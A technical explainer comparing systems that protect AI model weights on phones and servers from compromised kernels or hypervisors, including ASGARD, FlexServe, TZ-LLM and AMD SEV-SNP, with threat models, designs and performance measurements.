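ASGARD protects a company's model from someone who controls the phone's main operating system. In their conference slides, Moon and colleagues identify this attacker as the phone's owner. Running AI on the phone keeps the user's data private, but it also means sending the company's model to every user, some of whom may want to copy it. Kernel-level malware has the same power over Android as a dishonest owner, so the same defence applies to both.

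The attacker may control everything in Android, including its kernel and the large part of KVM that runs there. ASGARD trusts pKVM, the firmware at EL3 and TrustZone's secure area, which on this generation of chips can read pKVM's memory as well as Android's. It also assumes that the NPU has its own IOMMU and a working reset function.

Moon and colleagues' threat model excludes physical attacks and side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers a secret from indirect evidence such as timing. Excluding physical attacks is reasonable when the attacker is malware, but less so when the attacker is a dishonest owner, who can open the phone and tap its memory chips.

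### Why TrustZone was a poor fit

Earlier researchers mostly tried to protect neural networks with TrustZone. Phones fix TrustZone's share of the hardware when they start, and that share is small. It typically includes 10 to 32 MB of memory and no accelerator, because manufacturers leave the accelerator to Android, where every app can use it. Moon and colleagues compare ASGARD with four attempts to get around this:

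| System | Where the neural network runs | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| DarkneTZ | Last layers on the CPU in TrustZone, the rest in Android | Most layers have no protection |
| ShadowNet | Disguised layers on Android's accelerator, the rest on the CPU in TrustZone | Disguising data and switching back and forth take time |
| GPUReplay | On an accelerator that belongs to TrustZone | Can only repeat tasks that someone recorded beforehand |
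| StrongBox | On a GPU, with TrustZone protecting secure tasks | Needs changes to the EL3 firmware and the driver |
| ASGARD | On an NPU that belongs to a virtual machine | Adds a whole guest operating system to the trusted code |

TrustZone's secure area runs a specialised operating system that can't use the manufacturer's ordinary accelerator driver. A virtual machine can run Linux, so ASGARD uses Rockchip's own driver and AI software without changing how they work. ASGARD also doesn't modify the EL3 firmware, which is the manufacturer's proprietary code, so it is easier to adopt.

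### Three rules for sharing the NPU

The design has to satisfy three rules:

- Complete mediation: pKVM alone controls every hardware interface that could weaken the separation between virtual machines.
- Exclusive assignment: at most one virtual machine can use the NPU at a time.
- No residual state: nothing that one user leaves in the NPU remains for the next.

pKVM already tracks who owns each page of memory, and ASGARD extends this to devices. Software operates a device by reading and writing its registers, and on Arm chips each register has an address, just like a location in memory. pKVM can therefore take a device away from Android by removing the pages that hold its registers. Suppose that the toy phone's device registers come straight after its 700 pages of memory:

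| Page | Contents | Access while Android has the NPU | Access while the virtual machine has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 540 | Model weights | Virtual machine | Virtual machine and NPU |
| 700–703 | The NPU's main registers | Android | Virtual machine |
| 704 | The NPU's reset switch | pKVM | pKVM |
| 705 | Settings of the NPU's IOMMU | pKVM | pKVM |

pKVM claims pages 704 and 705 while the phone is starting, before an attacker can interfere. It finds them in a description of the hardware that the bootloader has already checked, so an infected Android can't direct it to a fake reset switch that does nothing. Android can reclaim pages that belong to a virtual machine, but never these two. pKVM may lend out page 704, which doesn't affect its own ability to reset the NPU.

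DMA goes through the IOMMU, as usual. When the virtual machine's driver has the NPU read page 40, the IOMMU sends the request to page 540. Other devices' IOMMU tables lack that entry, so malware can't use the camera or the network card to fetch the weights. ASGARD gives the NPU access to all of the virtual machine's memory rather than only the buffers each task needs. The virtual machine therefore needs no commands for changing the table, which leaves an attacker fewer ways to probe pKVM.

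Android still manages the IOMMU's power and clock, so malware might try to switch off the IOMMU while the NPU is running. On the RK3588S, each device shares its power and clock with its IOMMU, so switching off the NPU's IOMMU also switches off the NPU. Developers would have to check that this is also true of any other chip.

When control of the NPU changes, pKVM resets it, which clears its registers. In the full design, pKVM also reloads the NPU's firmware and runs a function that wipes its memory. The prototype doesn't reload the firmware because Rockchip provides no way to do so. It turns off the NPU's optional on-chip memory so that no part of a model can remain there. Traces might still survive in the circuits, but exploiting them would require an attack that the design excludes.

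Interrupts are harder to protect. An interrupt is a signal a device sends when it needs attention, for example because it has finished a task. Android receives the NPU's interrupts first and passes them on to the virtual machine.

### Checking one photo

Suppose a bank's app uses a secret model to check photos of identity cards, and malware controls Android's kernel. One check works like this:

1. Android starts the virtual machine, which boots only if the phone is genuine and locked and the bank has signed the software. Android fixes the virtual machine's memory in place and asks pKVM to prepare an IOMMU table for it.
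2. The first time, the bank's server uses attestation to verify the virtual machine, then sends it the model over an encrypted connection. Before shutting down, the virtual machine encrypts the model with its own key and stores it on the phone for next time.
3. The app puts the photo in memory that Android and the virtual machine share.
4. The virtual machine makes a call named `acquire_device`. pKVM checks that this virtual machine may use the NPU and that no other has it. It then gives the virtual machine pages 700 to 703 and activates the IOMMU table.
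5. The driver in the virtual machine writes commands to the NPU's registers, and the NPU fetches the weights and the photo by DMA.
6. The NPU raises an interrupt when it finishes or reaches a step it can't perform. Android forwards the interrupt, and the virtual machine performs the missing step on the CPU.
7. The virtual machine calls `release_device`. pKVM takes back the registers, deactivates the IOMMU table and resets the NPU.
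8. The virtual machine puts its answer, "genuine" or "forged", in the shared memory for the app to collect.

Steps 4 and 7 each took only a few hundredths of a millisecond, partly because pKVM reuses the IOMMU table it prepared in step 1. By comparison, *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that detaching a Rockchip NPU from its Linux driver and reattaching it takes 32 milliseconds, mostly because the driver has to set up the power and clock each time. In ASGARD, Android's driver does this once at startup and then becomes inactive. The virtual machine's copy of the driver writes its own power and clock commands to dummy addresses, where they have no effect. Moon and colleagues don't report a test in which Android apps and a virtual machine take turns using the NPU. FlexServe directly addresses the problem of sharing the NPU in this way.

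Android still manages the phone's hardware, so the malware can take back the NPU in the middle of a check. pKVM removes the virtual machine's access and wipes any memory that Android is reclaiming before it switches the NPU over to Android, so the malware gets an NPU with no weights in it. Accelerator drivers usually have a watchdog timer that detects when a device stops responding, and the virtual machine relies on this timer to end the task safely.

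### The weights are safe, but the photo is not

The photo and the answer both pass through Android, so the malware can read them. ASGARD protects the bank's model but not the photo of the customer's identity card. To keep the photo private as well, the phone would need to give the virtual machine direct control of the camera, as it does with the NPU.

Malware also can't alter the weights to make the model accept forgeries, but it can get the same result by changing the model's answer from "forged" to "genuine" before the app reads it. The virtual machine could sign its answers so that the bank's server could detect the change, though Moon and colleagues don't describe this. Even with signed answers, the malware could submit a photo of someone else's card.

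An attacker who controls Android can also submit as many photos as they like and might use the answers to train an imitation of the model. The virtual machine makes this harder by returning only a label, such as "forged", without the model's confidence score, which would give the attacker more information to train on.

### Grouping operators to avoid exits

Android and the virtual machine pass control back and forth several times for each interrupt. Android receives the interrupt and passes a virtual copy to the virtual machine. The virtual machine acknowledges it, which returns control to Android. Android gets the interrupt line ready for the next signal, then resumes the virtual machine so that its driver can respond. Delivering an interrupt this way takes 3.7 times as long as delivering it to a driver in Android.

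An exit is a switch from the virtual machine to Android. Neural networks can cause many exits because most NPUs can't run every operator (a single step in the network, such as a convolution or a rearrangement of data). When the NPU reaches an operator it doesn't support, it interrupts the CPU, which runs the operator instead. This happens often with modern networks because their designers keep inventing new operators.

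ASGARD reduces the number of exits by running the operators in a different order. Moon and colleagues illustrate this in their slides with a network of ten operators, in which the CPU has to run numbers 3, 6 and 9:

| Order | Sequence |
|---|---|
| Default | NPU: 1, 2 → CPU: 3 → NPU: 4, 5 → CPU: 6 → NPU: 7, 8 → CPU: 9 → NPU: 10 |
| Grouped | NPU: 1, 2, 4, 5, 7, 8 → CPU: 3, 6, 9 → NPU: 10 |

The default order hands work to the CPU three times, and the grouped order does so once. Grouping is possible because operators 4, 5, 7 and 8 don't need the results of 3 or 6.

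A tool groups the operators before the model runs. It first collects every operator that the NPU can run using the results available so far. When it finds no more, it does the same for the CPU, and it alternates between the two until it has placed every operator. Within each group, the operators can still run in whatever order suits other goals, such as saving memory.

This works best for networks with parallel branches. SSD-MobileNetV1, which finds objects in photos, has several branches that each extract different features. With grouping, its exits fell from 13 to 2. The researchers tested six networks in total:

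| Network | Exits, default order | Exits, grouped | Extra time, default order | Extra time, grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV1 | 1 | 1 | 1.39% | unchanged |
| InceptionV3 | 10 | 10 | 2.62% | unchanged |
| SSD-MobileNetV1 | 13 | 2 | 3.47% | −1.36% |
| SSD-InceptionV2 | 18 | 10 | 2.11% | 0.85% |
| Lite Transformer encoder | 26 | 16 | 15.16% | 6.07% |
| Lite Transformer decoder | 38 | 20 | 33.88% | 3.26% |

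The extra time is relative to running the same network in Android without protection. Exits matter most for the two Lite Transformer networks, which process text, because each run has many exits but lasts only a few milliseconds. The decoder's figure is for one step of text generation with 16 input tokens (words or parts of words). Grouping didn't increase peak memory use for any of the four networks it changed.

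Protection itself doesn't make SSD-MobileNetV1 faster. In their instructions for repeating the experiments, the researchers mention the grouped order only for ASGARD, so the unprotected runs apparently used the default order. Grouping would probably speed up Android too, so the last column may understate how much protection slows the models. The protected and unprotected runs also used different versions of the IOMMU driver, which could explain some of the smaller differences.

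### Comparison with ShadowNet and StrongBox

ShadowNet runs a network's linear layers, which do most of the arithmetic, on Android's accelerator. It first scrambles their weights to hide them. A program in TrustZone unscrambles each result, runs the next non-linear layer on the CPU, scrambles the output and sends it back to the accelerator. This exchange happens many times in a deep network.

In a separate end-to-end test with MobileNetV1, ASGARD took 2.01% longer than unprotected Android. It was 4.3 times as fast as the researchers' simulation of ShadowNet, and 1.4 times as fast as the simulation without ShadowNet's scrambling. The 2.01% is higher than the 1.39% in the table, probably because this test includes the time to acquire and release the NPU.

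Neither system's figure includes the overhead of passing messages between Android and the virtual machine. This omission favours ShadowNet, which passes them much more often. However, the researchers simulated ShadowNet with their own virtual machine setup, so the original TrustZone version might perform differently. They also compared the two systems on only one network. ASGARD's lead is large enough that it would probably remain in a fairer test, but the exact ratio is uncertain.

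Scrambling has problems besides speed. Wang and colleagues point out that developers often build on public models, which attackers can use to recover the scrambled weights. Most scrambling schemes also don't work with quantisation, which stores weights with fewer bits so that they fit in a phone's memory.

StrongBox's advantage over ASGARD is that it keeps the accelerator's kernel driver out of the trusted code. But it adds accelerator-specific code to the EL3 firmware, where a flaw would endanger the whole phone. Wang and colleagues also say that StrongBox doesn't protect the integrity of the AI software in Android that sends it work, and that it sets aside a fixed block of memory. Moon and colleagues compare StrongBox's design with ASGARD's but don't measure StrongBox's speed.

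### How much code has to work

pKVM had about 12,000 lines of code before ASGARD, according to the paper. ASGARD adds about 2,000 for the IOMMU driver and 200 for assigning and reclaiming the NPU, an increase of roughly 18%. Leaving power and clock management in Android kept another 13,000 lines out of pKVM. Even a small IOMMU driver can have serious flaws. One of the critical kernel flaws in Android's December 2025 bulletin was in IOMMU code.

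A bug in the virtual machine's own software might also leak the weights. The researchers started with the kernel of Microdroid, Google's cut-down Android, turned off 471 of its 915 options, and removed nearly all the standard Linux tools from the virtual machine. This reduced the virtual machine's software from 28 MB to 17.4 MB, not counting the model.

ASGARD also turns off several of the security barriers that ordinarily separate applications from the kernel, because this virtual machine runs only one application, which already has access to the weights. It keeps the defences against outside attackers, including integrity checks on the disk and a feature that makes it harder to divert a program into running code out of order.

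The result is still much larger than the operating systems that phones run in TrustZone. The researchers cite sizes of 1.5 MB on Google's Pixel XL and 0.2 MB on Samsung's Galaxy S7. About 5.6 MB of ASGARD's image is closed-source code from Rockchip, which includes its AI software and part of its NPU driver. That code processes photos that malware may have supplied, so a flaw in it could let malware take over the virtual machine with a crafted photo.

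Part of this code now has an open-source alternative. The Linux kernel documentation page *accel/rocket Rockchip NPU driver* describes a driver that powers the RK3588's NPU on and off, manages its buffers and submits jobs to it. Mesa3D, an open-source graphics project, provides the rest. If a future version of ASGARD used this alternative, outsiders could inspect the code that handles the weights.

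### Forged, missing and delayed interrupts

The NPU's interrupts pass through Android, so malware can withhold them. The virtual machine then keeps waiting for a result, and the bank's app stops working. Malware could disable the app in many other ways, so this gives it little new power.

A forged interrupt is more worrying. Suppose the malware sends the virtual machine a false completion signal while the NPU is halfway through a layer. If the driver accepts it, the next operator starts with incomplete data and the answer may be wrong.

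In theory, this could also expose weights. If an attacker could force the incomplete data to be all ones, an operator that multiplies its input by its weights would output the weights. Moon and colleagues think it would be difficult to turn this into a full attack. The weights would have to pass through many more layers, including some that discard information by setting negative numbers to zero, and the virtual machine returns only a label. These are good reasons to doubt that the attack would work, but the researchers don't report trying it.

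Research on other systems shows the danger of forged interrupts. *Heckler* (2024) describes how a malicious hypervisor can inject them to compromise confidential virtual machines on servers. *Devlore* (Bertschi, Sridhara and colleagues, 2024) reports that some Linux device drivers act on an interrupt without checking it. For example, one driver for a Qualcomm wireless chip waits for an interrupt signalling that the chip's firmware is ready. If an attacker forges that interrupt, the driver may start using the chip with outdated or corrupted firmware.

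Other drivers read the device's registers before they act on a signal. This would help in ASGARD, because Android can't alter the NPU's registers while the virtual machine has them. The registers would show that the NPU was still working, so the driver could ignore the false signal. Moon and colleagues don't say whether Rockchip's driver does this.

They suggest that pKVM could check interrupts in a similar way to Devlore, a system that Bertschi and colleagues designed for confidential virtual machines on Arm chips. Devlore lets the untrusted hypervisor keep managing interrupts but checks its work:

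1. Trusted firmware takes control of the chip's interrupt controller, so the hypervisor can't make it produce false signals.
2. Each genuine interrupt goes to that firmware first, which records it and then notifies the hypervisor.
3. When the hypervisor passes an interrupt to the virtual machine, trusted software looks for a matching record and checks the order and priority. If there is no match, it rejects the interrupt.

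In a simulator, Devlore blocked all 10,000 false interrupts that a malicious hypervisor sent directly to the virtual machine, and another 10,000 that the hypervisor tried to trigger through the interrupt controller. On a board from the same Rockchip family as ASGARD's, Devlore's checks slowed the handling of each interrupt by about 5% and a set of graphics tests by 0.06%. Devlore can't detect when interrupts are maliciously delayed, because the delays look the same as ordinary ones on a busy system.

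The overhead seems low enough for ASGARD, but Devlore changes the firmware at EL3, which ASGARD's designers wanted to avoid. Putting the checks in pKVM would leave that firmware unchanged, but pKVM would then have to receive the NPU's interrupts before Android does, and its trusted code would grow again.

### What the timing reveals

Malware can also learn from genuine interrupts. Each one may show that the NPU has reached an operator it can't run, and the time between two interrupts gives clues about which operators ran in between. An attacker could use this to work out part of the network's structure, which might help in building a similar model. Grouping probably helps too, since it leaves fewer interrupts to time.

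A model's structure is less valuable than its weights, and Moon and colleagues knew of no attack that had used interrupts to extract weights. Attacks that recover weights through side channels tend to need physical access to the device. But Android controls the NPU's clock, so malware could slow the NPU down, which might make small timing differences easier to measure. The researchers leave this possibility for future work.

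### Moving to other phones

To move ASGARD to another chip, developers mainly have to rewrite the code that controls the IOMMU and resets the AI accelerator. Moon and colleagues studied a port to Google's Pixel 6 but didn't build it. The IOMMU driver could be split between Android and pKVM, as on the Rockchip board. Resetting the Pixel's accelerator would be more complicated because only TrustZone's operating system can do it. pKVM would have to send that operating system a request, which would take longer and require additional drivers in the hypervisor.

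No published attack on ASGARD appears to exist, but later researchers have criticised its use of a virtual machine. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) object in *FlexServe* that the guest's operating system takes up extra memory and that virtualization slows the phone even when no protected model is running. On a Rockchip board similar to ASGARD's, Wang and colleagues found that second-stage address translation with 4-kilobyte pages slowed ordinary applications by 2.0% on average and 9.8% at most. A phone that already runs pKVM has at least some of this slowdown even without ASGARD, because pKVM keeps second-stage translation on all the time.

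*AgenTEE* (2026) raises a different objection, that the security of Android's protected virtual machines depends on the hypervisor. A flaw in pKVM could expose the weights no matter how carefully ASGARD handles the NPU. Moon and colleagues expect that ASGARD could also run on newer Arm chips that isolate virtual machines in hardware. These chips would encrypt the virtual machine's memory and protect the model even if an attacker took over TrustZone. Exits from the virtual machine would take longer on these chips, so grouping operators would save more time.

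## FlexServe: large language models on a phone with a compromised kernel

FlexServe runs language models of up to 8 billion parameters on phone-class hardware while protecting their weights from malware in the kernel. A model of that size needs more than 7 GB of memory, whereas each virtual machine in the ASGARD tests had 512 MB. It also has to share the phone's AI chip (NPU) with other apps. Wu and colleagues, of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, first described FlexServe in March 2026 and published a revised design in June.

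The model runs in TrustZone's secure area, known as the secure world, rather than in a conventional virtual machine. It is a program under the small operating system there. This is workable because a small hypervisor beneath the main operating system can hide any page of memory from that system and return the page later, which TrustZone can't do by itself. In the prototype, the main operating system is Linux, whose kernel Android also uses.

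### Why TrustZone's fixed division is a poor fit

TrustZone protects memory in a few large blocks. Microchip's *8.4.4.1 Region Access Filtering* describes a typical controller with eight fully programmable regions, each of which must be one unbroken range of addresses.

Even at 8 bits per weight, the weights of Llama 3.1 8B take up about 7.5 GB, far more than phones normally reserve for TrustZone. Reserving that much permanently would leave too little memory for everything else. Wu and colleagues found that a OnePlus 12 with 16 GB of memory was using 8.83 GB immediately after startup. When they reserved 8 GB for TrustZone on a 16 GB test board, a database on the board handled 43% fewer transactions per second.

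The phone could instead claim the memory when the user asks a question and release it afterwards. But free memory is usually scattered, so Linux has to move other programs' pages to create an unbroken block. With 8 GB of other data in memory, clearing an 8 GB block took 6.44 seconds, while collecting the same amount in scattered pages took 0.57 seconds. Clearing a block can also fail. In *CMA allocations fail due to pinned MOVABLE pages*, Google engineers Yescas and Singh (2025) describe a camera app that couldn't get 254 MB because a system update had temporarily fixed many pages in place.

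The NPU poses a similar problem. TrustZone can reassign the hardware quickly, but the driver's own record of the NPU's state is hard to transfer. Processing a 128-token prompt with Llama 3.1 8B took 30 seconds of computation without the NPU and two to three seconds with it.

### Hiding scattered pages

FlexServe's hypervisor, the Flex-Monitor, has one part at EL2 and another in the firmware at EL3. The EL2 part controls Linux's second-stage page table. The secure world can already read all of the phone's memory, so the monitor can make a page private to the secure world just by removing Linux's access.

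Suppose that the monitor occupies pages 0 to 99 of the toy phone and page 540 is free. FlexServe loads part of a model into it like this:

1. The program that runs the model asks the monitor for memory.
2. The monitor has Linux choose some free pages, including page 540. They don't need to be next to each other.
3. Linux reads encrypted weights from the disk into page 540.
4. The monitor removes page 540 from Linux's second-stage table and from the tables that control DMA.
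5. The secure-world program decrypts the weights.

Malware in the Linux kernel can read page 540 during step 3, but gets only encrypted data. After step 4, the processor blocks the malware's access to the page. The malware might try to reprogram the IOMMU so that a device can fetch the page, but the monitor has also hidden the IOMMU's registers and page tables from Linux. Any attempt to change them passes control to the monitor.

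The program's code stays in a small block of ordinary TrustZone memory. The hidden pages hold the weights and the key-value cache, the model's working record of the conversation. This cache grows with every token and, for Qwen3-8B, can reach about a gigabyte after 7,000 tokens.

### A sandbox for the ordinary driver

FlexServe uses the NPU driver in Linux, whereas ASGARD's virtual machine has its own copy. When the secure world needs the NPU, the monitor moves the NPU's registers and the pages that contain the driver's code and data from Linux's second-stage table to a separate one that serves as a sandbox. The driver runs there whenever the model uses the NPU, and the rest of the Linux kernel can't interfere with it.

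The monitor also changes the NPU's IOMMU table so that the NPU can reach only protected pages. Even if the driver gives it a wrong address, the NPU can't copy weights into Linux's memory. Switching modes takes 0.21 milliseconds. When the model no longer needs the NPU, the monitor returns the registers and driver to Linux so that ordinary apps can use the NPU again.

One possible weakness is that the driver runs in Linux when it isn't in the sandbox, and malware could alter it there. Wu and colleagues argue that data left over from ordinary use is harmless because each NPU task is independent of earlier ones. That argument doesn't cover altered code, and they don't describe checking the driver before it enters the sandbox. The IOMMU should still keep the weights from leaking, but an altered driver might make the model give wrong answers.

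### When the camera needs memory

Suppose the phone has two models in protected memory: a chat model that the user has been using all morning and a translation model that they used once. Page 540 holds some of the translation model's weights. The phone is short of memory when the user opens the camera, which needs 128 MB.

1. Linux notices the shortage and asks the monitor to return 128 MB.
2. The monitor passes the request to the secure-world program, which chooses the pages that are easiest to give up. Weights are easy because the disk still has an encrypted copy. The key-value cache has no such copy unless the program has already saved one, so the program would have to encrypt it and write it to the disk first. It therefore chooses weights from the less-used translation model, including page 540.
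3. The monitor tells Linux straight away that it can reuse page 540, and Linux assigns the page to the camera. The weights are still in it, but the second-stage table continues to block access.
4. FlexServe wipes the page in the background. If the camera tries to use it too soon, the processor passes control to the monitor, which makes the camera wait.
5. The monitor restores Linux's access, and the camera gets a blank page.

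When memory is plentiful again, FlexServe can reclaim some pages and reload the translation model. Linux sets how much memory the models may have, and the secure-world program selects what to keep in it.

Linux waited 2.89 milliseconds to recall 128 MB when FlexServe chose the easiest pages first and postponed the wiping, compared with 74.69 milliseconds when it did neither.

Malware could make the same request as the camera, but it would also receive blank pages. It could keep making requests to force the models out of memory, making the user wait for them to reload. Reading 8 GB from the test board's disk takes about 3.3 seconds.

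### Switching off second-stage translation

Second-stage translation slowed a standard set of processor benchmarks by 2.46% on average. Unlike pKVM, FlexServe can turn the translation off when nobody is using a protected model.

This is risky because the EL2 part of the monitor is in ordinary memory, where malware could modify it once the second-stage table no longer applies. So the EL3 part, which is in TrustZone's memory, hashes the EL2 part's code, data and page tables before turning off the translation. When a new request arrives, it checks the hash again before relying on the EL2 part. Restarting the protection takes about 3 milliseconds.

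Any weights in hidden pages would become readable as soon as the translation stopped. In the March version, Wu and colleagues turn it off only after releasing all the protected memory. In the June version, they turn it off after a period without requests and don't explain what happens to cached weights, but FlexServe would have to wipe them first to keep them secret. A phone therefore can't avoid the slowdown while keeping a model ready for the next question.

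FlexServe would also need changes to work on a phone with pKVM, because both need to control EL2. The phone's maker would have to combine the two.

### A TrustZone design without second-stage tables

Wang and colleagues, from the same institute, considered second-stage tables but rejected them because the tables would continuously slow ordinary apps and require extra trusted code to monitor DMA. Their system, TZ-LLM, presented at EuroSys in April 2026, keeps TrustZone's unbroken blocks of memory and tries to hide the time it takes to create them.

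A simple TrustZone program took 11.6 seconds to prepare Llama 3 8B. Starting the software took about 2.3 seconds, clearing memory 4.2, reading the weights 4.1, and decrypting them 0.9. TZ-LLM skips most of the software startup by loading a saved copy of the initialized program.

TZ-LLM shortens the rest by working on several layers at once. A language model always uses its layers in the same order, so while the processor and NPU compute one layer, it can clear memory for later layers, read their weights and decrypt them. If a computation becomes ready while the CPU is clearing or decrypting memory, the computation goes first. FlexServe uses a similar pipeline but doesn't need to clear an unbroken block of memory.

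TZ-LLM extends its protected block at the end as each layer arrives. When Linux needs memory back, TZ-LLM wipes and releases the last layers first. The early layers can stay in memory, so the next answer can start sooner while the later layers reload. This works well for one model, but TZ-LLM is less flexible than FlexServe about which pages it can return.

### Two drivers for one NPU

Wang and colleagues estimate that the full Rockchip driver and the parts of Linux it depends on contain more than 60,000 lines of code. They left this driver in Linux and wrote a second driver of about 1,000 lines for the secure world. The Linux driver manages the NPU's power and schedules its tasks, and the secure-world driver runs the protected ones.

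Suppose that a photo app and a protected model both want the NPU:

1. The model's driver prepares its task in secure memory and puts an empty placeholder in the Linux driver's queue.
2. When the placeholder reaches the front of the queue, the Linux driver hands the NPU to the secure driver.
3. The secure driver blocks Linux from the NPU's registers and directs the NPU's interrupts to the secure world.
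4. It waits for any task from the photo app to finish, then gives the NPU access to the model's memory.
5. It checks that the task is genuine, new and in the right order, runs it, and returns the NPU to Linux.

The order of steps 3 and 4 matters. If the NPU got access to secure memory while an ordinary task was still running, malware could use that task to copy the weights.

The NPU's interrupts go straight to the secure world, so Linux can't forge a completion signal as it might be able to in ASGARD. Wu and colleagues don't describe how FlexServe handles interrupts.

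### What the two teams measured

Both teams tested on development boards with a Rockchip RK3588 processor, 16 GB of memory and a solid-state disk, not on retail phones. They stored each model weight in 8 bits. Time to first token is the wait between sending a prompt and getting the first piece of the answer. The table's comparisons of this time include loading the weights from the disk.

| | FlexServe | TZ-LLM |
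|---|---|---|
| Board | NanoPC-T6 | Orange Pi 5 Plus |
| Models | Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters | TinyLlama, Qwen2.5, Phi-3 and Llama 3, with 1.1 to 8 billion parameters |
| Time to first token, compared with no protection | 4.4% longer on average | 5.2% to 28.3% longer |
| Time to first token, compared with TrustZone on the CPU | 7.15 times as fast on average | About 4 to 11 times as fast |
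| Speed of later tokens, compared with no protection | 3.0% slower on average | 1.3% to 4.9% slower |
| Speed of later tokens, compared with TrustZone on the CPU | 24.1% faster on average | 0.9% to 23.2% faster |
| Memory for the largest model | About 7.5 GB for the weights, plus the key-value cache | About 8.4 GB in total with a 512-token prompt |
| New trusted code | About 12,800 lines | About 2,300 lines, plus the existing llama.cpp and OpenSSL software |

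The columns aren't directly comparable because the teams used different prompts, baselines and amounts of competing data. Wu and colleagues didn't run TZ-LLM. The most similar system they tested was a TrustZone system that used a pipeline and the NPU but still needed an unbroken block of memory. FlexServe produced its first token 1.85 times as fast as that system on average, but the two performed about the same with no competing data in memory. FlexServe's main advantage therefore appears when memory is crowded, which is normal on a phone.

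Wu and colleagues' headline result is a tenfold speedup in time to first token, but the baseline is TrustZone on the CPU, and much of the speedup comes from using the NPU.

Protection adds much less time than loading the model. Wang and colleagues found that TZ-LLM took up to 8.5 times as long to produce its first token as an unprotected model that was already in memory. For 512-token prompts, the difference was 13% to 19%, because most of the loading happened during the computation. FlexServe also keeps parts of frequently used models in memory and loads the next model early when it detects an agent's usual sequence of steps. In ten agent tasks, it responded on average 2.94 times as fast as the improved TrustZone baseline.

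### The effect on other apps

Ordinary programs ran at 97.2% of their normal performance under FlexServe. However, they took turns with the model, so the test covered competition for memory space but not for the processor or the NPU. In a separate test from the March version, a database's response time rose to at most 1.31 times its usual level while FlexServe claimed 8 GB, compared with up to 3.27 times when a simple TrustZone system cleared an unbroken block of the same size.

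Wang and colleagues tested simultaneous use of the NPU by running image-recognition networks in Linux alongside a protected language model. Both slowed down, but splitting the NPU between Linux and the secure world added at most 3.8% to the image networks' slowdown and 3.0% to the language model's, compared with sharing it within Linux.

Xin, Shi and colleagues (2026) found that even an unprotected language model running on a phone's NPU increased the share of visibly stuttering frames in other apps by 153%, because the hardware gives the NPU's memory traffic priority. Neither FlexServe nor TZ-LLM was designed to solve this problem.

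### What each design trusts

FlexServe relies on the Flex-Monitor, the EL3 firmware and all the software in the secure world. Its own code is about 4,500 lines for the monitor and 8,300 for the program that runs the model. It also uses OP-TEE, an existing secure-world operating system.

TZ-LLM also trusts the EL3 firmware and the secure-world operating system, but not the other programs in the secure world. It adds only 112 lines of code to that operating system's 17,000, and its NPU driver runs without kernel privileges. The program that runs the model is based on the open-source tool llama.cpp. This program handles prompts that malware may have written, so a flaw in it could expose the weights.

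Putting a language model in the secure world also puts the rest of the phone at risk. If an attacker takes over ASGARD's virtual machine, pKVM still confines them to it. An attacker who took over FlexServe's program would be inside the secure world, alongside the software that protects the phone's keys. To get further, they would need a second flaw, in the secure-world operating system, which can read Linux's memory as well as its own. FlexServe requires the phone maker to sign the program, so independent developers could not install their own version.

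### What the kernel can still learn and disrupt

As with ASGARD, malware can read the prompt and the answer if they pass through an app in Linux. FlexServe signs a record that links each answer to its prompt, so a remote server can detect any change to either. The app on the phone can't rely on this check because malware could alter the app to skip it. FlexServe protects the whole exchange only if the request comes from another program in the secure world. Wang and colleagues designed FlexServe to protect the model's weights from the phone's owner rather than to protect the user's conversations from malware.

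Linux also supplies the memory and loads the files, so it can observe a model's activity from outside. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that TZ-LLM reveals the sizes of the blocks of weights and how long each NPU task takes. This could help an attacker work out the model's structure, though not its weights. Dummy loading and dummy computation could hide the pattern but would slow inference somewhat. Wu and colleagues exclude such side channels from their threat model. Because FlexServe requests more memory as the key-value cache grows, malware could probably estimate the length of a conversation without being able to read it.

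As with pKVM, a compromised kernel can also stop the model from running, for example by withholding the encrypted weights.

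## Confidential virtual machines: AI on a server whose hypervisor is not trusted

Cloud customers can run software on servers they don't control by using confidential virtual machines, whose memory the processor hides even from the hypervisor. When the lawyer in the HP example asks a remote AI service about a secret merger, HP's product can protect the question only until it leaves the PC. Malware that has taken over the cloud company's host could then read it in the server's memory. Qubes and pKVM wouldn't help, because both rely on a trustworthy hypervisor, and here the malware may control it.

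Malware in that position can read and write any part of the server's memory and change the second-stage tables. It can also pause a virtual machine, send it false interrupts and imitate its devices. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains how AMD's version of the technology, Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging (SEV-SNP), limits what malware can achieve with these abilities. Intel's version is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), and Arm's is the Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA). None of them can stop the host from switching off a virtual machine.

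### How AMD encrypts and checks a guest's memory

AMD's server chips contain a small separate processor, the AMD Secure Processor, which runs its own firmware. It creates a random key for each confidential virtual machine and loads the key into the memory controller without revealing it to the main cores. The memory controller encrypts data on its way to the memory chips and decrypts it on its way back. Data in the CPU caches stays unencrypted because encrypting it there would be too slow.

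Every memory request from a guest carries that guest's number, which selects the encryption key. If malware controls the toy computer's hypervisor and reads page 540, which holds some of the AI application's weights, it gets only encrypted data. The processor also encrypts the guest's registers whenever it switches from the guest to the hypervisor, which the original SEV of 2016 did not do.

Encryption alone doesn't stop the malware from changing which data the guest sees. The malware controls the second-stage table, so it could direct the guest's page 40 to a different real page, or put back an old encrypted copy of page 540. SEV-SNP prevents this with the Reverse Map Table, which has a 16-byte entry for every real page. The entry records which guest owns the page, which page number the guest uses for it, and whether the guest has accepted it. The processor checks this table after it has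 looked up the address in the usual way:

| What the malware does | What the Reverse Map Table contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves page 40 at real page 540 | 540 is the guest's page 40, and the guest has accepted it | The guest reads its own data |
| Directs page 40 to real page 300 | 300 belongs to another system | The processor blocks the access |
| Registers 300 as the guest's page 40 first | 300 is the guest's page 40, but the guest hasn't accepted it | The processor alerts the guest |
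| Directs the guest's page 41 to 540 | 540 is the guest's page 40, not its page 41 | The processor blocks the access |

Only the guest can mark a page as accepted, and the processor removes the mark whenever the hypervisor changes the entry. An alert about a page the guest has already accepted therefore means that someone has swapped the page, and the guest should shut down. Accepting the page again would let the malware switch between the two versions at will. The processor also blocks the hypervisor from writing to the guest's private pages, so the malware can't restore an old copy of page 540 in place.

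The guest still needs the hypervisor for some services, such as access to devices, but the hypervisor can no longer read requests from the guest's registers. The guest's kernel therefore writes each request, with as little detail as possible, into a page that both can read. The kernel has to copy the reply into private memory before checking it, as a Windows enclave does.

### Intel's approach

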